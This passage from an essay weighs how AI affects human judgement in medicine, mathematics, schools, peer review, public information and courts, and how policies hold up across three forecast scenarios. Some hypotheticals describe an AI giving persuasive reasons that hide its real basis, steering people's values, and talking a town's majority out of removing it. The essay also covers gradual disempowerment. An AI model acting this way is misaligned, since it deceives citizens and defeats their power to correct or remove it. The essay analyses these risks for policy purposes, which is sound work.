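The physician might reasonably reply that the system is right more often than she is, and that nothing suggested this case was an exception. Physicians already give much the same answer about laboratory tests they couldn't carry out themselves. Requiring her to endorse every decision personally could make things worse. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. If the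 physician approves 200 diagnoses a day and can't improve on any of them, her signature protects the hospital more than the patients. The people best able to answer for the results are those who chose the system, determined its uses and could have switched it off. Responsibility requires their judgement, but not a separate human judgement in every case.

Public decisions also raise the question of who has the right to make them. The philosopher David Estlund's reply to people who claim political authority because they know best is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Suppose an AI correctly predicts that a county would save 12 lives a year by closing one town's maternity ward and spending the money elsewhere. The town's residents could accept that prediction and still object if officials closed the ward simply because the AI recommended it. Philosophers who follow Rawls hold that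 people who exercise political power owe citizens reasons that those citizens could reasonably accept. The AI's recommendation would hardly meet that standard if residents had no way to assess it.

Citizens already live under many rules that they can't assess, such as limits on pesticides in food. Those who accept them do so partly because they know who set the aim and can vote that person out. An AI might also explain the ward's closure better than most officials would, but its explanation would have to give the considerations that actually settled the matter. If the system decided on one basis and then wrote whatever the residents would find easiest to accept, it would be persuading them without telling them why the ward closed.

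Pope Leo XIV raised a similar objection in a May 2026 encyclical, arguing that a more moral AI is not enough if only a few people determine its morality. Umbrello (2026), in *Industry Self-Flagging and the Insufficiency Critique of Alignment*, points out that this objection holds even if developers succeed completely in giving AI the values they intend, because it concerns who chose those values.

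A supporter of more AI government could answer by proposing a vote. If citizens chose to let an AI set hospital budgets for five years, and could take the power back at any time, the arrangement might be as legitimate as an independent central bank. Legitimacy therefore requires people to choose who makes public decisions, even if they don't make every decision themselves. They can't choose well if none of them can tell when an arrangement is going wrong.

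### Mathematics when proofs are cheap

These arguments are easier to judge in mathematics than in medicine, because AI can now prove theorems that no one had been able to prove, and no one is harmed if people keep doing mathematics slowly.

Bessis wrote his essay before the autumn's proofs. He follows Bill Thurston in thinking that mathematics exists to produce understanding, but he says the profession has always rewarded people for theorems. G. H. Hardy even thought that mathematicians who create could justly scorn those who explain. Rewarding theorems worked well because people could seldom prove a hard one without first inventing the concepts that made it manageable. A solution to a famous conjecture was therefore good evidence of a new idea, and hiring committees could reward proofs without judging ideas. If an AI can find proofs without developing concepts that people can use, a proof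 is no longer good evidence that anyone has developed such concepts.

Bessis's example is a formal version of Maryna Viazovska's work on how to pack spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions, which had won her a Fields Medal. The start-up Math Inc used AI to produce 200,000 lines of Lean code that verify her results. Many of the people who build the Mathlib library were angry because they had been working on the same project for years, and the new code lacked the clear, general definitions that others would need to build on it. Somebody still had to write those definitions, but for little reward, since Math Inc had already taken the credit for being first. Bessis expects mathematics to split into a layer that people understand and a layer of results that are certainly true but whose proofs nobody has followed.

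He also describes a "nuclear scenario" in which, within a year, an AI company produces a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians protest that nobody can understand it, and they look like sore losers. He didn't expect exactly this to happen, but the proof that Levent Alpöge and Claude produced in November was 17 million lines long.

Thurston wrote in 2011 that changes in how people think are a better measure of progress than the truths they discover. The date is evidence against the suspicion that mathematicians invented the emphasis on understanding as an excuse after they started to lose to AI. A stronger objection is that AI may learn to build concepts and tidy up proofs too. Bessis concedes that AI will probably surpass people in every kind of mathematical creativity at some point, but says that people, if they are still around, will still feel the need to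 understand the world. One of his readers found this concession unsettling and replied that if machines understand the world more clearly than people do, "this planet belongs to them".

Both could be right. If mathematics is for human understanding, as Thurston thought, then a theorem that nobody understands has not yet served its purpose, however good the machines become. But that understanding may affect only the people who have it.

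Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, is more concerned with who directs the subject. He thinks mathematicians should ask what they want to happen to mathematics, rather than keep asking what will happen to it. All true theorems are equally true and most have no direct use, so he thinks their significance comes from the value that people assign to them. Until recently, mathematicians could mostly avoid such questions by judging work on whether it solved a notoriously hard problem. Now they must argue openly about what good research is. Some value understanding most, while others value competition, enjoyment, teaching or practical uses.

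Braverman thinks people in a field should revise what they value as part of their job, even though outsiders may accuse them of moving the goalposts. He writes that nobody would blame appraisers for cutting the price of gold hours after somebody invented alchemy. He accepts that AI can help people explore and evaluate questions, but "a machine cannot decide what matters to us".

Mathematicians who took this advice could still let AI determine their values. If they responded to each new result by valuing whatever AI couldn't yet do, AI companies would be setting mathematicians' priorities by elimination. To avoid this, they would need a standard that doesn't change as AI improves, such as Thurston's.

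### Whether AI could predict or shape what people value

Suppose an AI could predict with 95% accuracy which new definitions mathematicians would still be teaching in 20 years. It would predict what was going to matter to mathematicians better than they could themselves. Braverman's claim would still hold, because mathematicians would make the definitions matter by continuing to use them, just as voters decide an election even when a pollster correctly predicts the result.

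The claim is less secure once mathematicians read the predictions. Suppose 100 research groups each choose between two areas. Forty will work on the first whatever the AI predicts, 40 will work on the second, and 20 will join whichever area the AI says most groups will choose. Whichever area the AI names will then get 60 groups. Either prediction would come true, so the AI's record of accuracy can't show which one it should have made. Whoever determines what the AI predicts also determines which area most groups work on, even though every group made its own choice.

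AI could also change people's values without predicting them. *Preserving the Meaning in an Age of Algorithms and AI* (2025) notes that technology can make people forget some of their unspoken values, often without anyone noticing. If AI assistants were more helpful with algebra than with visual geometry, mathematicians might care slightly less about visual geometry every year. Cosmos Institute describes a similar problem with satisfaction. If an AI shapes the preferences it satisfies, people who say they are satisfied may not be any better off.

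Braverman's claim is close to true by definition if he means that what matters to people depends on what they care about, but it could turn out to be false if he is predicting that people will keep control over what they come to care about. He also says that a community can be a credible reference point only if plenty of its members actively do the work. That would help people keep some control, because those who struggle with problems themselves get some evidence of what is interesting that no AI has selected for them.

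People have never formed their values free of influence, so AI's influence should be compared with that of teachers, fashions and funding bodies. One way to judge an influence is to tell people about it and see how they react. If mathematicians learned that an AI assistant had steered them away from geometry, and why, they might decide that their new interests were better or feel that something had gone wrong.

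### What an activity kept for its own sake can still guide

Bessis points out that people still go to the gym even though industrial robots are much stronger than they are. An activity can stay worthwhile long after machines do it better, but nobody relies on people who go to the gym to move freight. Similarly, chess players enjoy the game as much as ever, but what they think about a position affects nothing outside the game.

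Bessis doesn't accept that mathematics is like this. His essay was partly a reply to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who had said that AI would soon overtake people in mathematics because mathematics is a closed system with rules, like chess or Go. Bessis answers that mathematics, unlike games, has no winners and losers. He adds that people who grasp ideas such as sets or statistics make better sense of the world. If he is right, people who do mathematics for its own sake may still make better decisions about other things.

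Braverman hopes for something similar. Society once needed mathematicians to build complicated systems, and he thinks it will now need them to help keep people in charge of those systems. He describes numerate people throughout government and industry as "a form of defense in depth". But this argument again depends on those people being useful. It works best if they can sometimes tell that an answer is wrong, which becomes less likely as AI becomes more capable. They might still have to say what they want the systems to do, which also takes some numeracy when the options are complicated.

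Mathematicians' taste can also direct what AI works on. In October, OpenAI's model worked on about 4,000 problems because people had found them interesting. This influence lasts only while the people who control the computers share the mathematicians' interests or defer to them. Bessis himself thinks it would be rational to spend $10 billion of computing on the equations for plasma in a fusion reactor, even if nobody understood the results for another century or two, but he wouldn't say the same about the Riemann hypothesis. The demand for understanding therefore has most influence where the practical stakes are low.

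One way to tell whether people's judgement steers events is to ask what would have happened if they had reached a different conclusion. Imagine a town where an AI runs the hospital, the schools and the budget, and everyone is content. The residents study history and mathematics in the evenings, and every year they vote on whether to keep the AI in charge. They have always kept it. If a vote against the AI would really remove it, the residents govern the town, even though the vote has never changed who is in charge. If the AI could persuade any majority that turned against it to change its mind, the vote would be a formality, though the residents would benefit just as much from their studies. A visitor might watch for decades without being able to tell which was true. The residents could learn something by overruling the AI on a minor matter, such as the library's opening hours, but that would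 not show what would happen if they tried to remove it.

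## What each scenario implies for schools, research, public information and courts

Before a town decides whether to let an AI run its hospital and schools, its teachers must decide this term whether pupils may use chatbots, and its judges must decide whether their clerks may. They cannot wait to find out which scenario they are in, but they can ask which rules would be sensible in every scenario and which would do harm if the forecast behind them proved wrong.

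### Teaching

A teacher sets essays on *Macbeth* because pupils learn to read closely by writing them, and because she can tell from the essays what each pupil has understood. If a chatbot writes the essay, the pupil doesn't get that practice and the teacher can't tell what the pupil has understood.

In September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States restricted pupils' use of generative AI. New York City announced a one-year moratorium from nursery classes up to eighth grade, when pupils are about 13, covering nearly 600,000 children, two-thirds of the city's enrolment (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). High school students take two 45-minute lessons about AI, and up to 50,000 of them can join supervised pilots that use AI for at most about one lesson a week. Teachers may use AI to plan lessons but not to grade work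 or decide who moves up a year (New York City Public Schools, *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*).

Los Angeles went further than New York, imposing a one-year moratorium on AI use on district devices for all of its roughly 378,000 students, according to *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). Both districts had blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23, but within months New York's chancellor was ready to embrace it and Los Angeles was considering looser rules.

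These bans are hard to enforce. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, doubts that a whole district can turn generative AI off, because so much ordinary software now includes it. According to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026), New York is disabling AI features in 38 programs but had not named those programs a week before term, and officials admit they have little hard data on how much AI schools use. Pupils with phones can still have AI do their homework, so the bans mainly protect what happens in class.

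The evidence on learning somewhat supports caution, since students who let AI do their work tend to learn less, but it gives much less support for keeping out a good AI tutor. A bigger weakness of the moratoriums is that the districts may learn little from them. New York will get policy recommendations in April 2027, but if all younger pupils stop using AI at the same time, nobody can say how they would have done with it. The city could instead pick some classes at random to use a tutor and give all pupils the same supervised test. To have a good chance of detecting a gain as large as the one in the Taiwanese programming course (0.15 standard deviations), it would need about 1,400 pupils if it assigned them individually, and perhaps ten times as many if it assigned whole schools.

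The skills that schools should protect depend on the scenario. In the obsolescence scenario, nobody would need pupils' answers, so schools could drop much of the training meant to sort people into jobs. They could focus instead on understanding, the habits that learning builds and the ability to choose one's own aims. Voters would still need to know enough to notice when an arrangement with AI was going wrong.

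The intermediate-period scenario favours AI tutors, because AI would be best at explaining what people already know. But nearly all new ideas would come from people, and most of those people would need deep knowledge of some field. Schools would want to spend the time saved by AI tutors on problems that textbooks don't answer.

In the uneven scenario, pupils would need more practice at arguing from incomplete evidence, as they do in history, and less at producing answers that software can check. They would also need basic skills, such as enough number sense to see that an answer is ten times too big, even if they never do long division.

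Universities are working on how to test such skills when students have AI at home. *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends oral exams that students may prepare for however they like. During the exam, they have to explain why a definition is natural, say what goes wrong without one of its conditions, and repair a faulty argument. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) would restrict AI quite tightly during training, since "the goal of training a mathematician is not achieved by producing correct homework", but would let working mathematicians decide for themselves how to use it.

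Young children need to read, write and estimate in all three scenarios, so a one-year restriction for them risks little. A permanent restriction could deprive them of good teaching whichever scenario came true.

### Certifying research

When a journal or conference accepts a paper, it tells readers that experts think the result is correct, new and worth their time. Universities then use those decisions to choose whom to hire. In mathematics, proof-checking software can take over much of the work of checking whether results are correct, but AI has produced so many papers that it is harder to judge which results are new and worth reading.

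The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) received about 800 submissions in each of the past two years. Its organisers expect 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. If each paper gets three reviews, 1,600 submissions would mean about 48 reviews for each of the 99 programme committee members before they pass any to outside reviewers, compared with about 24 for 800 submissions. The organisers also worry about authors who cannot answer basic questions about their own papers.

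Bad papers can do harm even if no journal accepts them. Spielman (2026), in *The Big Reset in Mathematics*, describes people who use AI agents to collect conjectures from the web, feed them to other agents and post the output. A mathematician with a correct proof may feel obliged to find the mistake in a flawed one already posted before publishing, and has less reason to write a clear account of a problem that looks solved.

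The call for papers from STOC sets these rules for 2027, which the organisers regard as experiments:

- each author may appear on at most five submissions;
- every listed author must be human, named and responsible for the contents;
- authors must post the paper publicly and record a 20- to 30-minute video explaining it;
- authors may use AI but must disclose any substantive use;
- reviewers may use language models if the authors consent, but remain responsible for their reviews.

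Public posting removes one objection to AI in peer review, that reviewers might reveal confidential work to an AI company. The US National Institutes of Health gave that reason in 2023 when it barred its grant reviewers from using generative AI. However, naming the authors can bias reviewers. In a 2017 study of a computer science conference, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin found that reviewers who could see authors' names were more favourable to papers from famous authors and leading universities than reviewers who could not.

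*On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) proposes that every journal and conference in the mathematical sciences require detailed disclosure of AI use. A disclosure helps readers decide what to check, and it takes the author a paragraph to write. But it depends on honesty, and authors will be less honest if they expect reviewers to mark them down for using AI.

FOCS, the other leading conference in the field, is still asking its members what to do. In *FOCS community survey*, Rabani, Canetti and Servedio (2026) ask whether a strong result should be rejected just because the account of it is incomprehensible, and whether new questions and definitions should count for more relative to solutions of open problems. They also ask what to do if AI improves by several generations between a conference's deadline and its talks. The survey is non-binding and open until 4 January 2027.

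In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) propose a larger change. They think mathematics has had an "ownership culture", in which people earn jobs by being first to prove theorems, and that this can't last if AI does most of the proving. They want hiring committees to look for understanding, judgement and vision, and to rely much more on talks, interviews and long conversations. A theorem proved with a lot of AI help should count as much as one proved without it, because committees should assess mathematicians rather than where their theorems came from. Students would take oral examinations alongside supervised written ones and get more live mentoring, and a thesis would not have to contain the first proof of anything.

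They also describe a research group built around the same idea. Students and a faculty member discuss a problem and take notes, the faculty member gives the notes to an AI, and each student studies and checks a different part of its response. The group's success depends partly on how much the students have grown.

A long conversation is harder to fake than a paper, but it favours confident speakers, and a committee with 300 applicants would first have to draw up a shortlist, probably from papers. Huiberts, in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, recommends a practice already common in Europe, where applicants submit the three papers they are proudest of and the committee ignores how many others they have. That removes the reward for quantity, though AI could have produced all three. Committees could combine the two ideas by questioning shortlisted applicants closely about their three papers.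 Harlev (2026), a PhD student, urges committees in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* to state their new criteria in this year's job advertisements, since students have to decide now what kind of work to do.

In the intermediate-period scenario, people would still produce most new ideas, and papers would still be the main record of them. AI reviewers could compare a submission with everything published before and catch familiar mistakes. But they might undervalue an idea that broke with the literature they were trained on, so people should keep the final say on novelty. In the uneven scenario, journals should, wherever possible, require a formal proof or code that others can run, and save their human reviewers for judging importance and for fields without such checks.

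*Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026), a draft Dutch strategy, says that people must stay responsible for understanding results, judging their value and vouching for their correctness. Responsibility for correctness seems the easiest of these to give up. Checks by several independent programs are better evidence that a proof is correct than a professor's signature, provided someone has read the definitions.

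In the obsolescence scenario, human reviewers would make paper selection worse. A conference could still be a good place to learn what the machines had found, and the best explanations, rather than the hardest theorems, would deserve the longest talks. Etingof and Gerovitch argue that society should maintain experts for the same reason it maintains fire departments: nobody knows which expertise an emergency will require, and expertise takes years to build. Braverman estimates that the United States has roughly 8,000 academic research mathematicians. Even if each cost $250,000 a year, the total would be $2 billion a year, which a rich country can afford as insurance when it isn't sure which scenario it faces.

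### Informing the public

The public relies on reporters to find things out, on editors to refuse stories they can't support and on readers to compare one account with another. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes five tools that could use AI to help:

- context notes on misleading content anywhere on the internet;
- highlighting of persuasive but misleading rhetoric;
- records of how reliable public figures have been on each subject;
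- tests of whether AI systems are honest, unbiased and free of flattery;
- provenance tracing, which lets a reader follow a claim back to its original evidence.

The notes already exist in a limited form on the social network X. A volunteer proposes a note on a misleading post, other volunteers rate it, and the note appears only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. A simplified version of X's published formula is

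predicted rating = *m* + *g* + *h* + *v* × *s*

Here *m* is the average rating, *g* is how generous the rater is, *v* is the rater's viewpoint, *s* is the note's slant and *h* is how helpful the note is after accounting for slant. Software finds the values that best fit all the ratings. In the basic version, a note needs an *h* of about 0.4 to appear.

Suppose *m* + *g* is 0.2 for everyone, and 80 raters are on the left (*v* = 1) and 20 on the right (*v* = −1). If 90% of the left and 10% of the right find a note helpful, 74% of raters approve. In the formula, slant accounts for most of that approval (*s* = 0.4) and *h* is only 0.3, so the note stays hidden. A note that 70% of each side finds helpful has less support overall, but it has no slant and its *h* is 0.5, so it appears.

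Forethought would extend this to the whole internet as follows.

1. An AI system judges whether a passage needs context.
2. It writes a short note, with a longer sourced report for anyone who wants it.
3. Another system predicts whether a broad range of that page's readers would find the note helpful.
4. If so, the note appears in the reader's browser at once.
5. Readers rate it, and their ratings correct the predictions.

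Forethought guesses that processing a post would take about 1,000 tokens, or one to ten cents at 2025 prices. For a post with 10,000 readers, that is at most a thousandth of a cent per reader. Highlighting rhetoric as someone reads would cost much more. With five model calls per sentence, an hour's reading could use three million tokens, so highlighting makes sense mainly for texts that many people read or that affect important decisions.

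Some evidence suggests that AI can write such notes well. In a 2024 experiment, Soham De and colleagues had a language model combine several volunteers' notes on the same post into one. Participants preferred the combined note to the best existing one about three-quarters of the time. AI-written notes began to appear on X in 2025, and they need the same human approval as any other note. But people approve notes they find helpful, and both sides can like a note that is wrong. As AI gets better at writing what both sides like, their approval will become weaker evidence that a note is true. It would help if X also had experts check a random sample of the notes it displayed.

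Wikipedia has been more restrictive. Under a guideline that took effect on 24 November 2025, language models "should not be used to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The stated reason is that models are not good at this, which will eventually stop being true, if it hasn't already. A more lasting reason is that AI systems learn from Wikipedia, so an encyclopedia that people write from sources gives those systems and their users something other than AI output to compare with. That reason supports clearly labelling AI-written articles about as well as it supports banning them.

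In the intermediate-period scenario, AI could correct most false statements about known facts, but new facts would be scarce. Funding local reporting would do more good than building another fact-checking tool. In the uneven scenario, automatic notes would work for claims that a document or a measurement can settle, but on disputed questions they should present the competing arguments without endorsing one. In the obsolescence scenario, human raters would sometimes block accurate notes, and it might be better to let AI decide what was accurate. Provenance tracing and tests of AI honesty would then matter most, since almost everyone would depend on a few systems and their owners.

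### Deciding cases

Judges decide which witnesses to believe and how the law applies, and they usually have to explain why. By the end of 2025, courts in several countries had rules on how AI may help. Guidance for judges in England and Wales, updated in October 2025, accepts AI for tasks such as summarising documents, advises against using it for legal research that the judge can't verify, and makes judges personally responsible for what they issue. Interim guidance for the US federal courts from July 2025 warns against letting AI decide cases. The European Union's AI Act treats AI systems that help judges interpret facts and law as high-risk, and its preamble says that people must make the final decision.

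Two US federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, showed why such rules exist when they withdrew error-filled rulings in 2025. Each later explained that someone on his staff had used an AI tool for a draft. False citations and quotations are the easiest errors to prevent, since software can check whether a cited case exists and contains the quoted words.

It is harder to say what a person's reasons add, because they may not show what moved the judge. In an experiment published in 2016, Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave US federal judges an appeal in a war-crimes case, and varied both the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant was. The defendant's character had a large effect on the judges' decisions and the precedent had no detectable effect, but the judges' written reasons did not mention his character. When Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave the case to GPT-4o in 2025, its decisions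 followed the precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was. That is better if the law should apply equally to people we dislike, but worse if good judges sometimes soften a harsh rule.

A judge's reasons, like a model's, can leave out what produced the decision, but they are still useful. The losing side can see whether the court answered its argument, a higher court can correct a mistake, and other people can work out what the law requires of them. AI could write reasons that do all of this, but it can't supply a person who has to answer for the decision. That person might be whoever chose the system.

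Courts also rarely find out whether their verdicts were right. DNA tests have cleared several hundred convicted people in the United States, but most verdicts are never checked this way. In the uneven scenario, then, AI should check citations and find documents, while judges weigh testimony and choose sentences. In the intermediate-period scenario, AI could propose decisions in routine cases, such as claims for unpaid bills, and the parties would have a right to go before a judge. Judges would spend their time on new points of law. In late 2025, the American Arbitration Association introduced a similar system, an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued only in writing. A human arbitrator reviews the result.

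In the obsolescence scenario, a right of appeal to a human judge could do harm. Suppose an AI decides 970 of 1,000 cases correctly, a judge would decide 900 correctly, and their errors are independent. If every loser appealed and the judge's view prevailed, the judge would correct 27 of the AI's mistakes and overturn 97 correct decisions. It would be better to treat the judge's disagreement as grounds for further inquiry. People would still make the laws, decide what penalties are acceptable and keep the power to remove the AI.

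### A pause followed by a cap

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar derive a much broader policy from their knowledge-collapse model, in which accurate advice discourages the effort that replenishes shared knowledge. According to MIT's summary, a government would first temporarily ban agentic AI, meaning here AI that tells people what to do in their particular case. Once shared knowledge had recovered past the tipping point, the government would allow such AI again but permanently cap its accuracy.

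In the earlier numerical run of the model, people with an AI that is right 91.7% of the time succeed only about a quarter of the time by the fiftieth generation. If the next generation gave up AI, its success rate would fall to 19%, because it would lose the AI's advice before the knowledge came back. But its efforts would help the two generations after it succeed 52% and 74% of the time. If the government instead capped the AI's accuracy at 84.3% without a pause, the success rate would start at 23% and take about ten generations to approach its long-run level of 79%.

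A pause therefore makes sense mainly for a society that has already lost most of its general knowledge, and no one has shown that any society is in that position. A cap alone is a more serious proposal. If people respond less sharply to incentives (an elasticity of 1), the cap lowers long-run success only from 91% to 89%, which looks like a small loss for avoiding a possible collapse.

The first people to live under the cap would be worse off. In the run, the first generation to use AI would succeed about 82% of the time with the cap and 89% without it. A hospital, for example, could end up using a system that missed cancers a better one would have found. Nobody knows the right level for the cap, since the run uses invented values and the best level would differ between medicine and plumbing. People could also get uncapped advice from abroad.

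The cap makes least sense where AI contributes knowledge of its own, because in the model even a modest contribution prevents collapse. According to MIT, mandatory training also makes learning less likely to disappear. Requiring trainees to diagnose old cases unaided, or paying physicians to publish unusual ones, would protect the useful effort without making anyone's diagnosis worse.

### Asking people before they see the AI's answer

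Another proposal is to collect people's judgements before they see the AI's. This preserves the independence that makes a second opinion valuable, and an institution can do it for a small sample of cases. A hospital that makes 20,000 diagnoses a year could choose 1,000 cases at random and have physicians record their own diagnoses before seeing the system's. At five minutes per case, that would take about 83 hours a year.

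The hospital could use the disagreements to choose which of those cases to recheck. It could also use the sample to check whether its physicians were losing their skill, since 1,000 cases would very probably be enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 70% to 63% from one year to the next. If rechecking the disagreements no longer found more errors than rechecking random cases, the hospital could drop the exercise for that kind of diagnosis. Peer reviewers could likewise score a paper before asking a model about it, and judges could note a provisional view before reading an AI's summary.

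This is hard to enforce because people look at the system's answer before giving their own, much as some participants in Shen and Tamkin's pilots used AI when told not to. Hospital software could hide the answer until the physician had entered hers, but a reviewer working at home could still look. Emergencies also leave no time for a separate judgement. In the obsolescence scenario, the hospital would waste its 83 hours, but that is a small loss for learning that it was in that scenario.

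### Whether institutions would serve people they no longer need

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that schools, courts and governments may not go on trying to serve people, contrary to the assumption so far. Governments have needed people to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices, and companies have needed workers and customers. This has given people influence beyond their votes, because they could strike, refuse orders or leave. For example, a newspaper that needs reporters has to employ some who refuse to write what they think is false.

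If AI can do the work more cheaply, organisations that keep people involved will tend to lose to those that don't. This can happen without anyone planning it or any AI seeking power. A state that got most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to listen to voters, as has happened in some countries that depend on oil revenue. The changes could also reinforce one another. Rich AI companies could lobby for favourable laws, and media written by AI could make those laws seem natural, so people who resisted in one area would face pressure from the others. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be a permanent loss of human influence.

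One objection is that institutions already look after many people whose work they don't need, such as pensioners and severely disabled children. A defender could answer that these people have relatives who work and vote, and that no society has yet had a whole population it could do without. Norway is a better counterexample, because it grew rich on oil and its government still answers to its citizens. But Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, which suggests that the order matters.

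Another objection is that people will have AI too. If it does what they ask, it can watch officials for them, explain proposed laws and help them organise, so they should notice what is happening and stop it. This would help a good deal, but it wouldn't remove the competition. An honest AI adviser might correctly tell each company that it would go bankrupt unless it replaced its staff with AI. People would need to pass laws that bound all the companies at once, while they still had the influence to do so.

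The argument is about incentives, and it can't establish how strong they will be compared with law, habit and affection. The argument is strongest in the obsolescence scenario. In the intermediate-period scenario, institutions would still need people with new ideas, though perhaps not many, and everyone else might lose influence. In the uneven scenario, judges and other experts on questions whose answers are hard to check would keep some power to refuse.

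### Which measures survive a wrong forecast

Some measures are worthwhile in all three scenarios. Supervised tests without AI show what students and professionals can do by themselves. Disclosure helps readers see what to check, and automatic checks of citations and proofs catch clear-cut errors. A sample of independent human opinions shows whether people still add anything. Rules about AI should expire, as New York's does after a year, so that somebody has to justify them again with newer evidence. People should also keep a practical way to stop using an AI system, including staff who could run the service without it for a while.

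The most damaging mistake would probably be to act on the obsolescence scenario too early. A hospital that stops training physicians and then needs 20 may wait a decade for them, whereas training 20 it turns out not to need wastes several years of salaries and of the trainees' time. The same risk applies to closing mathematics departments, or to letting local newspapers go out of business because AI can summarise the news.

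The opposite mistake is to base permanent rules on AI's current limits. If AI became clearly better than judges at finding facts, courts would convict more innocent people under a law that reserved every verdict for a human. Requiring a physician to approve diagnoses she has no time to examine is wasteful in every scenario.

| Function | Obsolescence | Intermediate period | Uneven | Sensible in all three |
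|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Teach for understanding and choosing aims | Use AI tutors widely; spend the time saved on open problems | Protect basic skills and practice at hard-to-check questions | Supervised tests without AI |
| Certifying research | Let AI select; people explain and learn | AI checks against the literature; people judge novelty | Formal checks where possible, expert reviewers elsewhere | Disclosure; questioning authors in person |
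| Informing the public | Trace sources; test the few dominant systems | Pay for original reporting | Automatic notes only on checkable claims | Records of who has been reliable |
| Deciding cases | People make the law and can remove the system | AI proposes routine decisions; judges take new points of law | AI checks citations; judges weigh evidence | Published reasons and a route of appeal |
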